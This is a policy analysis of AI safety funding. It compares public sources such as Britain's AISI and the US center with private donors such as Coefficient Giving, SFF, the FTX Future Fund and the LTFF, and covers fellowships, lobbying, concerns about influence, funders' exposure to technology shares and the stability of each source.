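Some private money goes to people who work inside government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which started in 2022 with Open Philanthropy as its initial funder, trains people with technical knowledge and helps them find one- or two-year placements. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* lists Senate offices, congressional committees, the Defense Department and think tanks among the hosts. Most fellows in Horizon's early groups had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology.

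The fellowships help offices that lack experts or the money to hire them. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable assessment for donors, found that every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. A short private grant can therefore give the government expertise that lasts longer than the grant.

The US center could bring in people by a similar route. IFP suggests using the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and some other organisations. IFP also mentions borrowing staff from other agencies without reimbursing those agencies for the salaries. Both would help for a while, but IFP doesn't think they could support even the limited version of the center.

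### Lobbying for the US center

Donor-funded groups have also asked Congress to spend more on the center. On 21 April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations wrote to the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee, asking for funding for NIST and the center to rise above the 2026 level.

The signatories didn't list their funders, but at least two of them, FAR.AI and IFP, have had money from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest private funder. IFP made the most detailed case for a larger public budget, estimating that the center needs $84 million. Coefficient Giving describes itself as an early supporter of IFP, and in 2026 it hired IFP's co-founder Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

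Signatories from outside AI safety included the software company Workday, a software industry association, Carnegie Mellon University and the consumer group Public Knowledge. Some signatories could benefit directly from a larger NIST budget. FAR.AI, for instance, already sells testing to the European Commission and could bid for similar American contracts. IFP published the assumptions behind its estimate, so readers who distrust its funders can check the figures.

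It is unclear how much the lobbying achieved. Americans for Responsible Innovation had organised a similar letter the year before. MacKenzie, in *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, mentioned that letter when announcing that the House had voted to raise NIST's total funding from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion. But the center's funding stayed at about $10 million, and many other groups also wanted more money for NIST. If the lobbying succeeds, it will move work to an agency that the donors don't control, which suggests they aren't trying to keep the field dependent on them.

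### The proposed NIST Foundation

Donors may eventually be able to support the center more directly. The Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act would create a nonprofit foundation for NIST. FedScoop's *Bipartisan bill to foster public-private partnerships for NIST reintroduced in House, Senate* compares this foundation to those that already support the National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

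The sponsors argue that NIST can't work freely enough with universities and companies. The *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act*, from the Office of Senator Chris Coons, attributes delayed standards and missed opportunities to collaborate to limited funding. IFP thinks the foundation could pay for large fellowship programmes and joint projects with industry while Congress keeps funding the center's core work.

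The bill has supporters in both parties, including Obernolte. Four former NIST directors backed an earlier version, which passed the House Science Committee but never became law. Representatives introduced the current version on 1 April 2025, and AIP's *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act of 2025* (2025) showed no further action more than a year later. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

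The foundation could also crowd out public money. If donors paid for the center's fellows, appropriators might see less need to give the center a larger budget. The center could then lose staff if a donor lost interest. AI companies could also give to the foundation, so it would need rules to keep them from influencing tests of their own models. Britain already has a version of this problem, since OpenAI helps fund the Alignment Project and one of the project's original advisers, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board.

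### The charge of undue influence

Critics argue that donors linked to effective altruism use their money to shape public policy. Roytburg (2025) reported in November that David Sacks, then advising President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex." Sacks described it as a $1 billion campaign by a network of effective altruists.

A total of $1 billion over several years is plausible, since Coefficient Giving alone committed $519 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and 2025. But most of that paid for research and training, and Coefficient Giving publishes many of its grants. Sacks's explanation also leaves out people's ordinary reasons for distrusting AI, including fears for their jobs and privacy.

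Fellowships have drawn more specific criticism. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Horizon fellows sometimes worked on policies that mattered to effective altruists. Many people in the movement, for instance, support limits on selling advanced chips to China. Other critics feared that attention to distant catastrophes would distract Congress from regulating the harm technology companies were already doing.

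Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, responded to a related charge in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. He said he had followed every legal and ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Congress had passed the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring technical academics into government, and that Trump had used it too.

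This is a good answer to an accusation of misconduct, but it doesn't fully answer the concern that donors can decide which experts are easiest for a busy office to find. A fellow may follow every rule and still bring a view of AI risk that the donor selected for, perhaps unintentionally. The placements show only that donors had an opportunity to influence policy. To show that policy changed as a result, critics would need examples of decisions that a fellow's advice changed.

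Financial interests are easier to check. According to the Washington Examiner, Moskovitz moved a stake in Anthropic worth about $500 million to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He could no longer profit personally from policies that helped Anthropic, but the charity would still benefit from a higher share price while it kept the stake.

Funding for campaign groups can be harder to trace. Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safety, is a type of US nonprofit that can keep its donors' names private. Its largest disclosed individual donor is Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, who gave $500,000. In Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*, Cohen called the arrangement "pretty standard" and said he wanted to counteract the AI industry's political spending. That is a fair reason to give, but voters still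 can't tell who else funds the group.

Congress could reduce its dependence on outside fellows by hiring more experts of its own. Offices could then choose people from any background, including critics of effective altruism, but Congress would have to pay their salaries.

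## Which source of money is more stable

Public funding for AI safety has changed less from year to year than private funding. AISI's largest planned cut was about 9% of its original allocation, while the Long-Term Future Fund's giving fell by more than three-quarters in a year and the FTX Future Fund collapsed within days. But some donors make longer commitments than the US Congress does, and governments can change what an institute does without changing its budget. The main weakness of private funding is that most of it depends on technology fortunes that could lose value at the same time.

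### Four measures of stability

A nonprofit that wants to hire a researcher for three years needs to know how much its funder's budget changes from year to year and how far ahead the funder commits money. It also needs to know who could withdraw the money, how quickly they could do so, and whether the funder might later want different work for the same sum.

| | Yearly change | Length of commitment | Who can stop it | Change of purpose |
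|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 9% cut planned for 2026-27, later reversed | Plans to March 2030 | Ministers and the Treasury | New name and extra duties |
| The US center | Flat at about $10m, apart from a loan | A year or less | Congress, or the administration | New mission on the same budget |
| Coefficient Giving | +109% in 2025, at least +185% expected in 2026 | Two or three years for many large grants | Tuna and Moskovitz | Easy for new grants, harder for existing ones |
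| SFF | +24%, −15% and +83% | One round at a time | Tallinn and Moskovitz | Depends on each round's advisers and donors |

Of the four, the US center's budget changed the least from year to year. But in 2026 the center lost two directors and stopped publishing its tests of AI models, so an institution can be quite unstable even when its budget is flat.

SFF's giving has been the most erratic. Its annual totals were $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024, $35 million in 2025 and $64 million in 2026. Tallinn has said that cryptocurrency prices and the difficulty of selling some assets limit what he gives. He has also said that about half of his philanthropy doesn't appear in SFF's figures, so a fall in SFF's total doesn't necessarily mean that he gave less.

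SFF can also withdraw money quickly. Three days after announcing one of its main 2026 recommendations, SFF withdrew it because of the recipient's public statements. The donors refused to pay the rest of the grant, but the recipient kept a smaller one that SFF had already paid. According to Manifund, the total for the round fell by about $1.4 million in the two weeks after the announcement.

How SFF would divide its money was just as hard to predict as the total, since a track that SFF had expected to be small received almost half of the 2026 round.

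Among private funders, Jan Beckers has made the longest public pledge, promising €50 million over three to seven years through the GTR AI Safety Fund, or about €7 million to €17 million a year. Coefficient Giving's three-year grant to BlueDot Impact is more useful for planning because it is for general support, so BlueDot can decide how to spend it. Government contracts usually last for a fixed period too, but the agency specifies the work.

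### How governments commit and withdraw money

In Britain, a spending review sets departments' spending limits for several years, and Parliament votes on each department's budget every year. DSIT's 2025 settlement was £65 billion, according to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025). About £63 billion of that was capital funding, which includes AISI's money and is planned up to 2029-30.

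Capital budgets also changed less within the year. By late 2025-26, DSIT's capital budget was 1.2% below the spending review figure, while its day-to-day budget had nearly tripled, from about £400 million to £1.18 billion. A single programme inside the capital budget can still gain or lose much more than the total.

Ministers are a greater risk to AISI's funding than Parliament's yearly vote, because a government with a Commons majority can expect Parliament to approve its budgets. Civil Service World described AISI as a directorate of DSIT, so ministers could close or merge it much more easily than a body with its own statute. They can also revise its budget mid-settlement, as the Treasury did when it added £120 million in October 2026. The next general election is due by August 2029, a few months into the last year of AISI's current plan, and a new government could set different priorities.

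In the United States, Congress has to provide money every year and is often late. The Commerce Department's 2026 funding became law in January as part of a package of three annual spending bills, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). Arguments over programmes unrelated to AI can therefore delay the center's budget.

Congress passed a temporary funding measure for 2027 unusually early. The House approved it on 1 September, a month before the fiscal year began (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). It runs until 11 December, after the midterm elections. Temporary measures generally prevent agencies from starting new activities, so the center cannot yet expand towards the $27 million in the budget request. If the measure expired without a replacement, most of NIST's work would have to stop.

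Even an enacted appropriation may not reach researchers. FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* (2026) reported that Congress had mostly rejected the administration's proposed cuts to science, but that the administration still appeared to be withholding money at several agencies and had cancelled grants related to climate research and diversity. Zoe Lofgren, the Democrat expected to lead the House Science Committee from January, wants laws that specify more precisely how agencies must spend their money.

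None of the cancellations that FedScoop described concerned AI safety, and the administration has asked for more money for the US center. But the same agencies pay for some AI safety research. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which helped develop AI Forge, will lose its acting director at the end of the year, and the Senate has not confirmed a permanent one, according to AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026). AI Forge is new and has no projects yet, so it would be easier to delay than a programme with researchers already at work.

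### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, was the main donor to the FTX Future Fund. When the fund opened in February 2022, it planned to give at least $100 million in its first year and possibly $1 billion, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022). By June it had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute, and by September it reported $160 million in awards.

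FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The fund's leaders resigned the same day and warned grantees that the fund probably could not honour many of its commitments. Grantees had almost no notice, whereas AISI had about six months between the publication of its yearly budgets and the start of its planned cut.

The fund paid some grants in instalments, so grantees received less than it had awarded. By one rough guess from the time, they received about $100 million of the $190 million promised, including about $30 million in grants that outside regrantors had chosen.

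Only part of FTX's AI funding was for AI safety. *How FTX's collapse impacts AI* cites a New York Times count of more than $530 million that FTX had given or promised to over 70 AI-related organisations, but $500 million of that was an investment in Anthropic. The remaining $30 million or so is close to McAleese's estimate of $32 million for the Future Fund's AI safety grants in 2022, about 27% of what the four main funders gave that year.

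The collapse also showed that a multi-year grant is only as reliable as its donor. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, had a $5 million grant from a Bankman-Fried family foundation. It received the first instalment in February 2022, but the foundation put the 2023 and 2024 payments on hold. Our World in Data, which publishes research on global problems, avoided this because its trustees had looked into the Future Fund and turned down a planned $7.5 million grant.

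Some grantees then had to return money they had already received. When a company goes bankrupt, its administrators can try to recover earlier payments for its creditors. Effective Ventures' *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* says that its British and American charities paid back $26.8 million, the full amount they had received from FTX in 2022. Effective Ventures was then the legal home of the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours. It paid the settlement with FTX's own money or money from donors who had agreed to this use.

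BERI, a nonprofit that supports research on existential risks, also returned all its FTX money. The administrators investigated $6.5 million in payments to the Center for AI Safety, according to Cointelegraph's *FTX probes $6.5M in payments to AI safety group amid clawback crusade*. Their deadline for filing claims was November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, though they and individual grantees could agree to extend it. So for two years, grantees could not be sure they would keep even the money they had received.

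A fall in a solvent donor's wealth would not normally lead to such claims, so FTX's collapse is a poor guide to what would happen if Meta's shares fell. It is more useful as a warning about depending on one donor. FTX supplied about a quarter of the main funders' giving in 2022, while Coefficient Giving supplied about two-thirds or more of the listed donations in 2025. If Coefficient Giving stopped giving, the field would lose a much larger share of its money than it lost with FTX.

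### The Long-Term Future Fund and the Navigation Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund declined more slowly. It gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024, but its public database shows only $1.2 million for 2025. The number of grants fell from 100–200 a year to 20. Some of the drop may reflect late reporting, since the fund added seven older grants to its 2026 figures in October, but missing entries are unlikely to explain such a large fall.

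The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026 with about $3.7 million left, three times what it had given in 2025, so lack of money was evidently not the main problem. The fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives several other reasons for closing. The managers had found work they thought more valuable, including Lightcone Commons, and other funders now made many of the grants the fund had once made almost alone.

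Some of the fund's most promising grants also created legal or reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed it. These included grants to individuals, companies and groups working close to politics. The manager who explained the closure had begun to choose grants partly by what the centre could easily handle. A fund can be unstable even when it has plenty of money, because there may be nobody willing to keep giving it away.

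The managers planned to spend about $2.8 million of the balance on existing applicants and other projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons. The other $0.9 million went to the Transformative AI Fund, which has a similar purpose and one full-time employee. EA Funds, which runs the new fund, is betting that much more philanthropic money will arrive soon. By 1 November the new fund had not published any grants, so applicants who had relied on the old fund could not yet judge its replacement.

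The Navigation Fund's money for AI safety may never have arrived. Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency billionaire, set up the fund in November 2023. A recruitment post described a job distributing $20 million a year for AI safety, but *The Navigation Fund*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that the $20 million was for several causes. The announcement has since disappeared from the fund's website, and Manifund concluded that the AI safety money seems not to have materialised. If all $20 million had gone to AI safety, it would have equalled about half of SFF's giving in 2024.

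Smaller private programmes have also stopped. The Future of Life Institute paused its PhD fellowship in autumn 2026 while it reassessed the programme. The AI companies' joint AI Safety Fund announced no new grantees in 2026 and appears to be winding down. Governments also end programmes, as NSF did with its safety competition, but they usually publish the terms and deadlines in advance, so applicants have some idea when the funding will end.

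### Donors' exposure to technology shares

Shares in technology companies fell sharply in autumn 2026. In October, Meta lost $124 billion in value after investors reacted badly to its AI spending plans, according to Ingham's *Meta loses $124bn in value as AI spending plans hit US tech* (2026). In early November, a wider fall cut the fortunes of the world's richest people by $185 billion, EconoTimes' *AI Stock Selloff Cuts $185 Billion From Bloomberg Billionaires Index* (2026) reported. By mid-November, AI shares had lost $6 trillion in value, according to International Business Times' *AI Stocks Lose $6 Trillion. Pension Funds Face Hidden Exposure Risks* (2026).

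A fall in technology share prices could hurt many of the largest AI safety funders at once. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, now part of Meta, and Eric Schmidt made his at Google. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly in OpenAI. Tallinn and Moskovitz were both early investors in Anthropic. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that Moskovitz and Tuna's stake would now be worth billions. A nonprofit now holds that stake, so a lower share price would reduce the money available for charity but not their personal wealth.

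If every donor met its plans for 2026, Coefficient Giving, the OpenAI Foundation, SFF, Lightcone Commons and Schmidt Sciences would supply about 74% of private funding. Adding Macroscopic, another early investor in Anthropic, raises this to about 80%. The share that depends on technology stocks is probably somewhat lower, because Coefficient Giving also has other donors and some of the people behind these funders may have sold many of their technology shares. The funders don't publish enough about their investments to show how much they have diversified.

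The effect of a fall in share prices on grants would depend on how a foundation sets its budget. Suppose a foundation has $20 billion in shares and gives away 5%, or $1 billion, each year. If the shares fall by 30%, it has $14 billion left. Keeping to 5% would cut its grants to $700 million. It could keep giving $1 billion, but that would be about 7% of its assets, and its money would run out sooner if the shares did not recover.

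Kahn put Moskovitz's fortune at $6.8 billion in November 2022, after a steep fall in Meta's shares. Coefficient Giving expects to give away $2 billion across all its causes in 2026, a rate that would use up a fortune of that size in less than four years. The comparison is rough, because Good Ventures has its own assets and other donors now contribute, but it suggests that the current rate of giving depends heavily on the rise in technology shares since then.

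Owning AI shares may also help donors give more when safety research becomes more urgent, because the shares should rise if AI develops quickly. Tallinn has used a similar argument to defend investing in AI companies. But Meta's shares fell because investors disliked how much it planned to spend on AI, which did not suggest that AI development was slowing. Donors could therefore lose money while the risks that worry them are growing.

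Government budgets are less exposed to a crash. It would reduce tax revenue and might lead to spending cuts, but closing AISI would save only about 0.005% of British public spending. It is too early to tell whether the autumn falls affected donations, because Manifund's figures stop on 1 November and most of the year's large grants had been agreed by then.

### Political pressure on donors

Politicians can damage a private foundation's reputation, investigate it or change its tax treatment, even though they don't set its budget. In the best-known attack on AI safety donors, David Sacks claimed in November 2025 that effective altruists were behind a $1 billion campaign.

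Moskovitz is an easy political target because a Republican administration that wants fast AI development could see him as an opponent. The report that Jacobine quotes describes him as one of the biggest Democratic donors in the country and the largest funder of AI safety nonprofits. He also told the newspaper that Anthropic and its competitors "should slow down and stop racing".

Sacks's attack did not visibly deter Coefficient Giving, which then planned its largest year of AI grants. A tax investigation would be a more serious test, because it could take up staff time and make other donors reluctant to join. Political pressure might also affect Coefficient Giving's search for many new donors, since some of them will have businesses that depend on good relations with the government.

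Political pressure can also affect grantees. FedScoop reports that political appointees now take part in some federal grant decisions. A university or nonprofit known to take money from a prominent Democratic donor might worry that this would hurt its application. Political pressure has already affected the US center more directly, since officials reportedly removed Collin Burns because he had worked at Anthropic.

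### The case for each source, and for using both

The best argument for public money is that one person's bankruptcy or change of mind cannot suddenly end it. AISI knows roughly what it will receive until 2030, and even its planned cut would have left it with about 91% of its original allocation for 2025-26. Its funding also doesn't depend directly on the value of the companies it tests.

But this security mainly benefits AISI's own staff. Outside researchers have much less, as the missing second round of the Alignment Project showed. For a nonprofit that had budgeted around that round, the British government would have been no more reliable than a private donor.

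The argument that private money is more stable rests mostly on Coefficient Giving. It has funded AI safety since 2015, through several changes of government in Britain and the United States, and its larger grants can last two or three years. It can also keep funding research that a new administration dislikes. For a nonprofit, a signed three-year grant from Coefficient Giving is probably more secure than anything the US center could offer. But this record is weak evidence about private funders in general, because the money came largely from one couple.

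A group can protect itself by taking money from both government and philanthropy. Suppose a nonprofit needs $10 million a year, and each possible funder has a 10% chance of withdrawing in any year. The table compares relying on one funder with taking half the money from each of two, assuming the two decide independently.

| Result in a given year | One funder | Two equal funders |
|---|---|---|
| Loses nothing | 90% | 81% |
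| Loses half its income | 0% | 18% |
| Loses all its income | 10% | 1% |

The average loss is the same, but with two funders the nonprofit is much less likely to lose everything. It is more likely to lose only part of its funding, which it might survive with some savings or a few months to find another donor. The assumption that the two funders' cuts are independent should hold better for a public and a private funder than for two technology billionaires, because an election and a fall in share prices usually have different causes.

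Few nonprofits in the field have a nearly equal split between public and private money. Public money probably makes up less than 10% of FAR.AI's income, so its European contract could not keep it going for long if its donors stopped giving. Some organisations take no public money at all. Astralis, for example, refuses funding from governments and major AI companies, which protects its independence but leaves it relying on private donors.

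Combining many funders in one programme doesn't guarantee stable funding either. The AI Security Institute (AISI) brought public bodies, companies and philanthropists together in the Alignment Project, so the programme could probably survive losing any one backer's money. But AISI ran the selection process, and when it decided not to repeat the programme in 2026, researchers could no longer reach all 16 backers through one programme.
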